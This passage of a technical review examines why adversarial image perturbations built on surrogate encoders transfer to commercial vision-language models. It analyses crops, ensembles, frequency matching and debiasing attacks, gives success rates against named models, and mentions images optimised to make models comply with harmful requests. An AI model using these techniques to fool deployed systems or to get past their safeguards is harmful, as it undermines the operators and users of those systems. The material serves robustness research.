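When the victim had also trained with Mixup, alignment was 0.160 for a Mixup surrogate and 0.038 for an ordinary one, which fits the idea that common training data produce common features. But the Mixup surrogate fooled these victims on only 54% of images, compared with 69% for the ordinary one. Assuming that both measurements used the same strength of Mixup, alignment at the original image is an imperfect measure of how much of an attack two models will share. A likely reason for the lower success is that Mixup mostly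 reduced smoothness on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues did vary the attack's augmentation in one experiment, using a surrogate trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights in a flat region of the training loss. At an ε of 4, adding random resizing and padding to a momentum attack raised success on VGG-16 from 69.6% to 74.7%, while success on DenseNet-121 stayed at about 92%. Results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so even the gain on VGG-16 is uncertain. The experiment didn't measure gradient alignment, so it doesn't show whether augmentation brought the gradients closer together.

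### The missing premise

The fourth explanation depends on two claims. The first is that averaging over transformations favours features that are stable under them. This is almost true by construction, because gradients that change sign between views cancel. The second is that other models also use these stable features. If they didn't, augmentation would make an attack more robust on the surrogate but have no particular effect on victim models.

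The second claim is credible because objects appear in photographs at many sizes and positions, and any model that recognises them well has to handle that variation. A feature that survives resizing and cropping is therefore useful to every such model, and models trained on similar photographs will tend to learn it. Patterns that depend on the exact position of each pixel are less useful, so different networks are less likely to learn the same ones.

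*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives evidence that networks share even features that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a network assigned it to another class, relabelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class in real photographs. They call these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse them. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also more vulnerable to adversarial images made using the original network.

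These results explain why adversarial images transfer at all, but not why augmentation improves transfer, because the experiment did not compare augmented attacks with plain ones. A non-robust feature is fragile under adversarial changes to the pixels, but it isn't necessarily fragile under cropping. For example, a small perturbation can easily erase a fine texture covering the whole image, yet that texture still appears in every crop.

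The case against the second claim is that a feature can survive every crop and still be peculiar to one model. Suppose that, through some accident of training, a surrogate associates a faint green tint with frogs. The tint is the same in every crop, so averaging over crops would preserve it, but it would not affect a victim model without that association. Cropping can also remove features that models share. Many models may recognise a beach partly from the arrangement of sand, sea and sky, which is lost in a crop that contains only sand.

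Which transformations help should therefore depend on which features models share. Colour jitter may have performed poorly in M-Attack because it leaves the surrogate's peculiar features intact. But the explanation fits every result if the only evidence that a feature is shared is that an attack using it transferred. Testing it requires an independent measure of what models have in common, such as gradient alignment with and without augmentation. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for classifiers, but with Gaussian noise instead of crops.

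### Perturbations built without a real image

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied image–caption models, looking for the part of a perturbation that depends more on the surrogate than on the picture. They built perturbations on three kinds of input: a real photograph, Gaussian noise redrawn at every step, and the average of all the images in the dataset. The last two contain almost no recognisable content. For each input, they designed the perturbation to lower the similarity between image and caption, then added it to the real photograph.

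The surrogate was the transformer version of CLIP. Compared with perturbations built on real photographs, those built on noise or the average image lost more of their success on the joint image–text models ALBEF and TCL. They kept more of it on the convolutional version of CLIP. Gradient alignment with ALBEF and TCL was higher for perturbations built on real photographs. For those built on noise or the average image, alignment was higher with the convolutional CLIP than with ALBEF or TCL.

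Yu and colleagues call the part that does not transfer "surrogate-specific bias", but "family-specific" may be more accurate. Perturbations with no real content still transferred comparatively well between the two versions of CLIP, which have very different image encoders but share a contrastive training objective and a developer.

The noise condition also counts against the missing premise, since it is at least one case in which stability under random changes to the input did not make a feature widely shared. The noise changed at every step, so the perturbation had to work on a changing input, much as it does in an augmented attack. The perturbation still relied heavily on features that ALBEF and TCL lacked. Crops of a real image could behave differently, because noise is so unlike a photograph that each encoder may respond to it in its own way.

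### Removing the surrogate's bias

Yu and colleagues turned this observation into an attack, DeBias-Attack. It keeps a second, reference perturbation, which it builds on the average image with a little fresh noise. At each step it computes the main gradient $g_m$ and a reference gradient $g_r$, the latter by adding the reference perturbation to the real photograph. If the two point in similar directions, it subtracts part of the overlap:

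$$d = g_m - \beta\,\frac{\max(g_m^\top g_r,\, 0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ removes the whole overlap, and setting $\beta = 0$ applies no correction. The attack adds $d$ to the gradient at the current adversarial image and takes the sign of the sum. It also changes one word of the caption.

The table shows how often the attack prevented models from finding the right caption for an image, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

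| β | TCL | CLIP with a transformer | CLIP with a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 89.5% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| 1.5 | 88.7% | 61.6% | 64.5% |

The correction helped on both versions of CLIP, which differ most from ALBEF, and slightly hurt on TCL, which resembles it. We would expect this if the subtracted component reflects features that ALBEF shares with TCL but not with CLIP. The evidence on TCL is unreliable, though, because the paper's main results list 97.7% for what seems to be the same attack at the same settings. The peak at 0.9 is also surprisingly sharp, since removing the remaining tenth of the overlap should matter little. The researchers chose this value using results on the same victim models, which probably makes the main results look somewhat better than they should.

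The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than the ablation. It shows that, to first order, the correction raises the victim's loss only if the victim's gradient points against the reference gradient. A victim that doesn't share a feature would more often have a gradient unrelated to it, so the theorem would predict no effect. However, the theorem leaves out the sign function, which makes every pixel move by the same amount in the real attack. Removing a component that doesn't affect the victim therefore lets more pixels follow the components that do.

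A further check used the victims' own gradients. Compared with the uncorrected main perturbation, the final one raised the loss on 99% of images for TCL, but on only 76% and 79% for the two versions of CLIP. The correction's change to the perturbation also aligned best with TCL's gradient, with a cosine of 0.008 compared with about 0.001 for CLIP. If the method worked mainly by removing what is peculiar to ALBEF and its relatives, TCL should have benefited least. But the two perturbations also differ in another way, since the final one combines two gradients per step and the main one follows only one.

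DeBias-Attack never crops or resizes the attacked image. The only random change is the noise in the reference image, and adding it raised the attack's success rate on the transformer version of CLIP from 65.9% to 70.1%. So the study supports the claim that models share some features and not others, but leaves open whether augmentation finds the shared ones.

Yu and colleagues also compared DeBias-Attack with GLEAM, an attack that does transform its input. GLEAM did better when the surrogate was TCL and the target was the closely related ALBEF (98.2% against 93.4%), but far worse when the surrogate was the convolutional CLIP and the target was TCL (36.1% against 59.1%). Augmentation might mostly help an attack find features that are common within a family of models, but the two attacks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show it.

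### Shared directions in the embedding

Contrastive encoders can also be tested for shared features without an attack. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which an encoder's embeddings of a set of photographs vary most. If different encoders have learned similar features, their leading directions should order the photographs similarly.

When eight CLIP-type encoders embed the same 1,000 images, the ten directions with the most variation have an average overlap of 0.598 across all pairs of encoders, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same ten-dimensional space. The average is 0.115 for the ten directions with the least variation and about 0.01 for random directions. Projecting one encoder's embeddings onto another's ten directions with the most variation preserves 16.8% of their variance, compared with 0.35% for the ten with the least.

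The encoders are therefore most alike in how they represent the broad differences between photographs. This comparison is a reasonable way to look for shared features, and it doesn't depend on whether any attack succeeds. But it uses unaltered photographs, whereas an attack depends on how the embedding changes with each pixel. Two encoders can order photographs the same way and still have nearly orthogonal gradients, because different pixel changes may move an image along the same direction of the embedding.

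There is some evidence that the leading directions help an attack. An attack that compares embeddings only along these ten directions, with several reference images for each source image, averaged a 94.2% success rate on seven open vision-language models. When a small trained network replaced principal component analysis and compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers, the success rate was still 90.9%, so most of the success doesn't depend on using the leading directions. The attack used random transformations in both cases, so these figures don't measure what the transformations contributed. To find out, one could measure how far an adversarial image moves along the leading and the weakest directions, with and without source-side crops.

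### Many encoders instead of many views

A more direct way to find shared features is to build the perturbation on many encoders, since a pattern that affects only one of them will have little effect on the average across them. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, did this with pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on any image. The pattern has to lower the average similarity between an image's embeddings with and without it, across many ImageNet photographs and several encoders.

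Computing gradients for all 64 encoders at every step would be expensive, so the attack chooses 4, 8 or 16 of them, depending on the size of the pool. For each encoder $i$ it computes the score

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains after the perturbation, $n_i$ is how often the attack has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices so far. It then picks the encoders with the highest scores, which are those that the current pattern fools least or that it has rarely tried. This resembles an augmented attack with few views per step, except that the attack draws models instead of transformations. According to Huang and colleagues, the rule for choosing encoders is not the main reason the method works.

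The resulting pattern transferred to new images, new datasets and CLIP encoders outside the pool, and to vision-language models that answer questions or write captions. Transfer improved with the size of the pool, but some of that improvement may come from the number of encoders per step, which increased with the pool. A larger pool is also more likely to contain an encoder closely related to the victim.

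Yu and colleagues found that perturbations built without real content transfer poorly, with the largest losses between families of models and comparatively good transfer from one version of CLIP to another. The universal perturbations in X-Transfer can't depend on the content of any particular photograph, but their success is compatible with this finding because all the surrogates are CLIP encoders and many vision-language models contain one. Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP encoders share a weakness that has little to do with what a picture shows, though how far it extends to encoders trained in other ways is a separate question.

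X-Transfer's algorithm uses no random crops or resizing, so it shows that attacks can find shared features without augmentation. It also suggests a test of whether augmentation finds the same features. If random crops help by filtering out features peculiar to one encoder, they should improve transfer a lot when the attack uses a single encoder and much less when it uses 64, because averaging over 64 encoders would already remove most of those features.

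## What random crops do in feature matching

The four explanations treat cropping as one random transformation among many, but Li and colleagues, who built M-Attack around cropping, think that source-side crops change what the perturbation contains, because each crop has to resemble the target image on its own.

### The proposed mechanism

Li and colleagues started by examining failed attacks. In earlier feature-matching attacks, the perturbation's values were spread almost evenly over the allowed range, and no part of the picture stood out. When these attacks failed, victim models often described the images vaguely, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". This happened in 6% of AttackVLM's failures on GPT-4o and in 76% of failures on Gemini 2.0 for AnyAttack, which relies on large-scale pretraining. Li and colleagues infer that the models detected something unusual but couldn't identify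 it, so the perturbation needed clearer content.

The even spread of values is weak evidence for this, because a distribution does not depend on how the values are arranged. A photograph of a dog can have evenly spread brightness values too. The vague descriptions are more informative, but Li and colleagues counted them only for three earlier attacks, so we can't tell whether M-Attack's failures are any less vague.

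Their proposed remedy is random cropping. When an attack compares whole images, it can raise the similarity with a pattern that works only if the encoder sees all of it. Cropping breaks up such patterns and leaves those that still work inside a crop, which should look more like recognisable pieces of the target image. Successive crops overlap, so each step refines some of the detail earlier steps added and fills in areas they missed.

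Li and colleagues express this as two conditions. Any two crops should share some area, and each should add something new. Their formula for the second condition requires only that two crops together cover at least as much area as either one alone, which is true of any two crops, even identical ones. But they clearly intend the crops to differ, because they write that identical crops would turn the method back into whole-image matching.

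They also argue from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If we split both images into parts and pair each part with its best counterpart, the total cost can be lower than if we compare the whole images. But M-Attack pairs its crops at random, so it doesn't get the lowest-cost pairing. A lower cost on the surrogates also wouldn't explain better transfer, since whole-image matching reached the highest surrogate similarity and transferred worst.

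### Crop size and the centre of the image

M-Attack's crops keep between half and all of the image. Two crops that each keep more than half must overlap, which satisfies the first condition automatically. Li and colleagues also tried other ranges, with these attack success rates:

| Share of the image kept | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| 10–90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
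| 50–90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50–100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Large crops worked best. With 100 images per cell, the differences between the last two rows are within the margin of error.

The table fits poorly with the idea that random cropping spreads content across many regions. A square crop that keeps half the area has sides 71% as long as the image's, so it always includes the central 41% of the image's width and height. An attack could therefore put all its content in the centre and have it appear in every crop. Crops that keep 10–40% of the area need not share any region, so they would force the attack to spread content across the whole picture, yet they did worst. But small crops have another disadvantage. Enlarging a crop that keeps 10% of the area magnifies it about three times, so content that fills the crop is small in the picture the victim model receives.

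The same geometry affects Li and colleagues' heatmaps, which show the perturbation building up in the middle of the image. Li and colleagues interpret this as content shared between crops. But a pixel outside the crop gets no update, and pixels near the edge are often outside. With square half-area crops, a pixel a tenth of the image's width from two adjacent edges appears in only about 12% of them. The perturbation would therefore build up in the middle whatever the image showed there.

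### What happens without the crops

The main ablation compares four versions of the attack, which crop both images, only the source image, only the target image, or neither. Most attacks failed without source crops, but removing target crops made little difference. The paper reports in one passage that cropping both images worked slightly better on Claude, and in another that cropping only the source image did. We might expect this inconsistency if the difference is negligible.

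Li and colleagues also explain why rotation and translation were fairly good substitutes for the source-side crop, while colour jitter was not. Rotation and translation push part of the image out of the frame, so each view contains only a region of it, whereas colour jitter leaves the whole image in view. On this account, the attack works when the encoder has to recognise the target's content in part of the source image.

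That is a reasonable interpretation, but rotation and translation also move the parts of the picture that remain in view, which colour jitter does not. The transformations that worked both removed content and moved it, so the ablation can't separate the two effects.

### Why the two crops are not interchangeable

Source-side and target-side crops look alike in M-Attack's code, but Zhao and colleagues point out that only the source-side crop affects which pixels the attack updates. The target-side crop only changes the target embedding.

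A short calculation supports the distinction. Let $\hat u$ be the embedding of the source crop and $\hat v$ the embedding of the target crop, both scaled to length 1, so that their cosine similarity is their inner product. If the attack draws the two crops independently, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat u^\top \hat v\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat u]^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\hat v].$$

The target image never changes, so the mean embedding of its crops, $\mathbb{E}[\hat v]$, is a fixed vector for each encoder. On average, cropping the target image has the same effect as aiming at this vector. When the crops keep at least half of the image, the vector is probably close to the embedding of the whole image, which would explain why removing the target-side crops mattered so little.

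The source side doesn't simplify in this way. The attack keeps changing the source image, and $\mathbb{E}[\hat u]$ depends on how the encoder responds to every possible crop of it, so raising the average similarity requires a different perturbation from the one that would work best on the whole image.

A target-side crop still adds gradient noise within a single step. If the crop contains only background, such as a patch of sky, the attack uses that step to make the source image resemble it.

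### Related images in place of target crops

M-Attack-V2 therefore transforms the target image more gently and, for each target, retrieves two auxiliary images with similar CLIP embeddings from COCO, a public collection of photographs. The attack also matches the source crops to these images, giving each a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the target image.

Zhao and colleagues justify the change with a bound on drift, the average distance between the embedding that the attack aims at and the embedding of the unaltered target image. They assume that the encoder moves an embedding by at most $\kappa$ times the distance that the pixels move. Let $a$ be the average pixel change from a strong target-side crop, $\tilde a$ the change from a gentle transformation, and $d$ the average distance between the embeddings of the auxiliary images and that of the target image. Then

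$$\text{drift}_{\text{strong crop}} \le \kappa a, \qquad \text{drift}_{\text{auxiliary}} \le \kappa \tilde a + d.$$

The second bound is $d + \kappa\tilde a$, because an auxiliary image starts at an average distance of $d$ from the target and the gentle transformation moves it by at most $\kappa\tilde a$. This bound is lower than the first if $d$ is less than $\kappa(a - \tilde a)$.

The argument depends on $\tilde a$ being much smaller than $a$, which is doubtful for the attack's transformations. They keep at least 90% of the image, but they also mirror it half the time and rotate it by up to 15 degrees. Mirroring a photograph barely changes what it shows, but it changes most of the pixels, possibly by more than a crop would. The transformations may well change the image's embedding only slightly, but the bound measures the change in pixels. Low drift can't be the only aim, since an untransformed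 target image has none. Zhao and colleagues also want the auxiliary images to cover more of the meanings close to the target's, and the bound doesn't measure coverage.

By the calculation above, matching several images is also equivalent to matching one weighted average of their embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of the target image and both auxiliary images have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one another. Each auxiliary embedding is then 37 degrees from the target's, but at these weights the two together rotate the direction the attack aims for by only about 7 degrees. This small change might still move the attack away from details that affect only one encoder's embedding of one photograph.

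The measured benefit of the auxiliary images is uncertain. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, removing them from the one-crop version lowered success by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna and by 8 on GPT-6 Astra, although keyword matching on GPT-6 Astra improved slightly. With 100 images, only the drop on GPT-6 Luna is large enough to suggest a real effect.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran M-Attack-V2 without auxiliary images, on 1,000 image pairs and with the same three encoders as M-Attack. It still beat M-Attack by 14 to 23 points on all six standard commercial models. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the auxiliary images, although Yuan and colleagues didn't run the version that includes them.

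### Matching frequencies

Matching the embeddings of crops is an indirect way to match local detail. Vision transformers also output a vector for each patch of the image, and some later attacks match both these vectors and the embedding of the whole view.

Yuan and colleagues' own attack, FRA-Attack, does this through frequencies. They argue that neighbouring patches have highly correlated features, so a crop's embedding mostly repeats what the whole image's embedding already contains. FRA-Attack therefore applies a discrete cosine transform to the sequence of $P$ patch vectors, $e_0, \dots, e_{P-1}$:

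$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{P-1} e_n \cos\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)k\Big].$$

$F_k$ captures slow changes along the sequence when $k$ is small and fast ones when $k$ is large. The attack takes the ten strongest components with $k \ge 10$ from each of the two images and matches them.

This high-frequency band, which Yuan and colleagues describe as fine detail, also includes the broad layout of the picture, because the sequence runs through the image row by row. In an encoder with 14 rows of 14 patches, a difference between the left and right halves of the picture repeats every 14 patches, which puts it in the band at $k = 28$.

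In a separate step, the attack weakens the high frequencies of the gradient with respect to the pixels. This amounts to blurring the gradient, so the step resembles the translation method.

The table gives success rates on the 1,000 pairs. An attack counts as successful here if the similarity between the two captions exceeds 0.5, a stricter threshold than Li and colleagues' 0.3.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
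|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| M-Attack-V2, no auxiliary images | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| FRA-Attack, no gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| FRA-Attack, no frequency matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

Frequency matching added 3 to 6 points. Without it, FRA-Attack still beat M-Attack by 15 to 25 points, so most of its advantage comes from other changes. Momentum probably accounts for a large part, since removing it from FRA-Attack lowered average success from 60% to 38% in a smaller test on the same three models.

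The gradient filter helped on two models and slightly hurt on Gemini 3 Flash. Its strength needed careful tuning. In a test on six models, average success was 62.8% without a filter, 69.0% at the chosen strength, and 53.5% with the strongest filter.

These results don't show that crops are redundant. The paper's description of its surrogates includes random crops, although its pseudocode omits them, and the ablation in the table changes only the filter and the frequency matching.

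### Changing colour and matching patches

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) return to colour augmentation in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. At each step, their attack, IAU-FOA, makes five views of the adversarial image by multiplying its pixel values by 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4. It also multiplies the red, green and blue values in each view by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, then averages the gradients across the views. This is meant to make the perturbation withstand changes in exposure and white balance that the victim model's preprocessing might introduce.

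These views resemble the colour jitter that did badly in M-Attack, but the two papers needn't conflict. Li and colleagues used colour jitter instead of crops, whereas IAU-FOA combines colour changes with patch matching and five surrogates, two of which are not CLIP encoders. Jia and colleagues report that IAU-FOA outperforms earlier attacks, but that advantage reflects all the attack's parts together.

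To match local detail, IAU-FOA sorts each image's patch vectors into ten clusters and pairs the clusters by optimal transport, giving less weight to those without a good counterpart. An earlier version, FOA-Attack, had the clusters but not the colour views or the flexible pairing. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by only 2 to 4 points on the three models in the table. We might expect such small gains if crops helped mainly by making the attack match local detail, because explicit patch matching would then add little to an attack that already crops.

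Jia and colleagues also prove a theorem about transfer, which covers the pairing of clusters but not the colour views. Under its assumptions, one small step guided by optimal transport brings the image closer to the target on the victim model than a step that pairs every cluster equally with every other.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Each cluster in the source image must have one true counterpart in the target image, closer than any other cluster by some margin. With ten clusters and the paper's settings, that margin must be more than about 0.26 in cosine distance. Source and target images usually show unrelated things, so true counterparts may not exist. IAU-FOA relaxes its pairing for this reason, but the theorem covers only the strict pairing. The theorem also assumes that the victim's gradient favours the true pairs, which is close to assuming that the surrogate and the victim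 share features.

### Three readings of the crop effect

If crops add recognisable content to the source image, the content must be subtle, and "recognisable" must mean recognisable to image encoders. Zhao and colleagues showed people images attacked by four methods and asked them to pick the half that looked most altered. People picked M-Attack's images only about 30% of the time. The content is also easy to remove. Against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 43% of images after light denoising with a diffusion model and 4% after heavier denoising, compared with 95% in Li and colleagues' undefended test.

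When Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack with its crops but only a single CLIP encoder, it succeeded on just 1–2% of images against the three models in the table. Evidently, one encoder can recognise content in every crop without other models recognising it. The strict threshold may hide some partial successes, but the result suggests that crops work together with multiple encoders, which narrow the content down to what several models recognise.

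Another explanation is that crops make the perturbation robust to changes in scale and position. A victim model may resize an image or cut it into tiles before encoding it, and its patch grid may fall in different places. A pattern that works only at one size and alignment would then fail. This explanation fits the crop-size results, since crops of 50–90% never give the encoder the whole adversarial image, yet the attack works well on victims that receive all of it. Rotation and translation would also provide some of this robustness, but colour jitter would not. However, written-in content would also work at several scales, so the crop-size results don't support one explanation over the other.

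Crops may also help because contrastive encoders were trained on them. OpenAI trained CLIP on random square crops and used no other augmentation, so the encoder had to match a caption to whatever part of the picture remained. Its gradients on a cropped image may therefore reflect features it learned to rely on, while its gradients on a recoloured image may be less meaningful. This could explain why colour jitter failed and, if training crops usually kept most of the photograph, why the smallest crops failed too. However, rotated views worked fairly well even though CLIP wasn't trained on them, which is evidence against this explanation.

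Three experiments would distinguish between these interpretations. Each would measure how much a change improves transfer over whole-image matching, keeping the encoders, number of views and loss the same.

| Change to the attack | If crops write in content | If crops give robustness to scale and position | If crops match the encoder's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the source image and pad it, losing nothing | Little gain | Most of the gain | Little gain |
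| Apply a random part of the perturbation, without moving or resizing the picture | Most of the gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Crop as usual, but with encoders trained without crops | Full gain | Full gain | Little gain |

In the second experiment, the attacker would add the perturbation only inside a random rectangle at each step and leave the original pixels everywhere else. The encoder would still receive a normal photograph in its usual position, but each part of the perturbation would have to work without the rest.

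Xie and colleagues' classifier attack resembles the first experiment because it resized and padded images without removing anything. Transfer improved greatly, so it is plausible that crops also help through robustness to scale and position. But their attack only had to cause a wrong label, which requires no content from a target image, so the same transformation might help much less in feature matching.

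## What the victim adds: other encoders and the language model

A vision-language model resizes the image or cuts it into tiles, then passes it through an encoder, an adapter and a language model. The attacker's surrogates stand in for only the encoder, usually with different weights. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore divide transfer into two conditions. The perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must persist through the adapter and the language model.

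### The same attack on different victims

M-Attack has used the same crops and three CLIP encoders since 2025, so its results on different models show how much its success depends on the victim. Li and colleagues tested most of the earlier models in the table, and Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 and all the newer ones.

| Developer | Earlier models | Models tested for the October 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
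| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-5 98% | GPT-6 Astra 40%, GPT-6.1 Sol 40%, GPT-6 Luna 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 85% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 78% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 88% |
| xAI | not tested | Grok 4.7 95% |

OpenAI's models were once the easiest to attack and Anthropic's the hardest, but the newer models reverse that order. The six newest models all had the same judge, so the change from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol as judge can't explain why their results range from 24% to 95%. The attack was also identical for all six, apart from a slightly smaller step size for Claude, so augmentation alone can't explain the range.

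Victims with similar success rates can also differ more in how vulnerable they are than the table suggests, because rates near 100% leave little room to vary. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget from 16 to 8, M-Attack's success rate fell to 75% on Grok 4.7 and 47% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the two rates had been only seven points apart at 16. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 57% of images against Grok 4.7 at a budget of 4, about the same as its 60% against GPT-6 Astra at 16.

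### Resizing, tiling and compression

Li and colleagues resize their images to 224 pixels a side. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 pixels a side, so the adversarial image is first enlarged to 1.5 times its width and height. An area that filled one 16-pixel patch in a surrogate becomes 24 pixels wide and falls across two or three of LLaVA's 14-pixel patches in each direction, which could break a pattern tied to the surrogate's grid.

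Tiling is a harder test. M-Attack's source-side crops always keep at least half of the image, so the attack is never optimized to make smaller pieces resemble the target image. If a victim model cuts the image into four equal tiles, each tile contains only a quarter of it. Some systems also encode a downscaled copy of the whole image, which would preserve the effect even if the attack failed in every tile.

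The developers of commercial models rarely publish these details, so the evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues compressed the adversarial images as JPEGs at quality 75, which removes some fine detail. M-Attack-V2's success rate barely changed on GPT-4o (99% to 97%) or Claude 3.7 (67% to 68%), but fell from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. Ordinary processing can therefore weaken an attack more on one victim than on another.

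### Patch size and the victim's encoder

Zhao and colleagues tested how well a match carries over between encoders by building images on one encoder at a time and scoring their similarity to the target image on nine others. They used 1,000 images and left out crop averaging and the auxiliary images.

Patch size mattered a great deal when the victim encoder had large patches. With OpenAI's 32-pixel CLIP as the victim, images built on OpenAI's 16-pixel CLIP scored 0.37. Images built on a 32-pixel CLIP that other researchers had trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, scored 0.58. Sharing a patch size helped more than sharing a developer. Patch size made little difference when the victims had 16-pixel patches, since images built on either 32-pixel encoder scored about as well as images built on another 16-pixel encoder. A plausible reason is that an encoder with small patches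 can still detect a pattern coarse enough for large ones, while a fine pattern blurs together inside a large patch.

The same effect seems to appear in commercial models. The next table gives success rates for pairs of surrogates with the same patch size. DINOv2 is an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
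| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

Claude 3.7 resisted every surrogate pair except the one with large patches. Its low success rate under M-Attack, which used only one encoder with 32-pixel patches, therefore looks more like a mismatch with the surrogates than a general resistance to adversarial images. Its encoder may have large patches, or the system may shrink or smooth images first, which would also favour coarse patterns. In either case, the attack needed different surrogates, because random crops, which can make a perturbation work at several positions and scales, didn't make the fine-patch ones effective against this victim.

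### Adding encoders other than CLIP

The DINOv2 pair succeeded on 91% of images against GPT-4o, although neither encoder had learned from captions. Adversarial images can therefore exploit features that don't come from CLIP's training objective. But encoders may not all share these features equally. With the base version of DINOv2 as the victim encoder, images built on CLIP encoders scored 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 to 0.45 for images built on other versions of DINOv2.

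If commercial encoders also respond to features that CLIP lacks, adding surrogates from other families should improve transfer. Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, to M-Attack-V2's four CLIP encoders and changed nothing else. The success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. It also rose slightly on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it was already at least 95%.

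The size of the gain is uncertain, because the four-encoder attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra varies between experiments. The gain would be only four points if measured against the attack's highest rate on that model, 69%. Some improvement still seems likely, because the rate rose on all six victims, and the share of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions that matched at least half of the target's keywords rose from 50% to 62%.

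It is less clear that the new encoders helped because they differ from CLIP, since the attack also went from four surrogates to six. Two more CLIP encoders might have done as well. An earlier comparison on older victims kept four surrogates but replaced one CLIP encoder with DINOv2. Success on Claude 3.7 was 63% or 65%, depending on which encoder DINOv2 replaced, compared with 67% for CLIP encoders alone. Success on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 was too close to 100% to show much difference. So DINOv2 was about as useful as the CLIP encoder it replaced. The gain on the GPT-6 models could come from the larger ensemble, from InternVL3, or from something specific to those victims.

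The right encoders are also not enough. MPCAttack, another feature-matching method, uses three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, and succeeded on 48% of images against GPT-6 Astra. M-Attack-V2 reached 74% with the same five encoders. But on GPT-6.1 Sol, M-Attack-V2 reached 62% with these five, about the same as with its original four CLIP encoders. Either adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B doesn't always help, or the results vary by more than ten points between runs.

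### When images optimised on the output fail to transfer

Feature matching uses only the encoder. An attacker with the weights of a whole vision-language model can instead change the image until the model produces a chosen text. This uses more information about the surrogate, but the resulting images have transferred poorly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that images optimised to make such models comply with harmful requests had little or no effect on other models. This was true even when they optimised one image on eight models together. Rando and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion that year.

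Gupta and colleagues argue that an attack on a model's input can transfer, while an attack on its internal representation usually can't unless the two models' representations line up. They illustrate this with two networks that give identical outputs. The first computes $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation and $w$ reads out the answer. The second has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the readout $Q^\top w$, so $Q$ cancels. If we add the same vector $r$ to both representations, the outputs change by

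$$w^\top r \quad\text{and}\quad w^\top Q\, r.$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation in $d$ dimensions and $r$ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, the second change is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ times as large as the first. For a representation with 1,024 numbers, this ratio is about 2.5%, and the second change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. Among ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, perturbations of the input transferred well, while perturbations of a hidden layer mostly did not. In language models, perturbations of the internal vectors transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model, whose representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They rarely transferred between independently developed models, whose representations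 had a similarity below 0.05.

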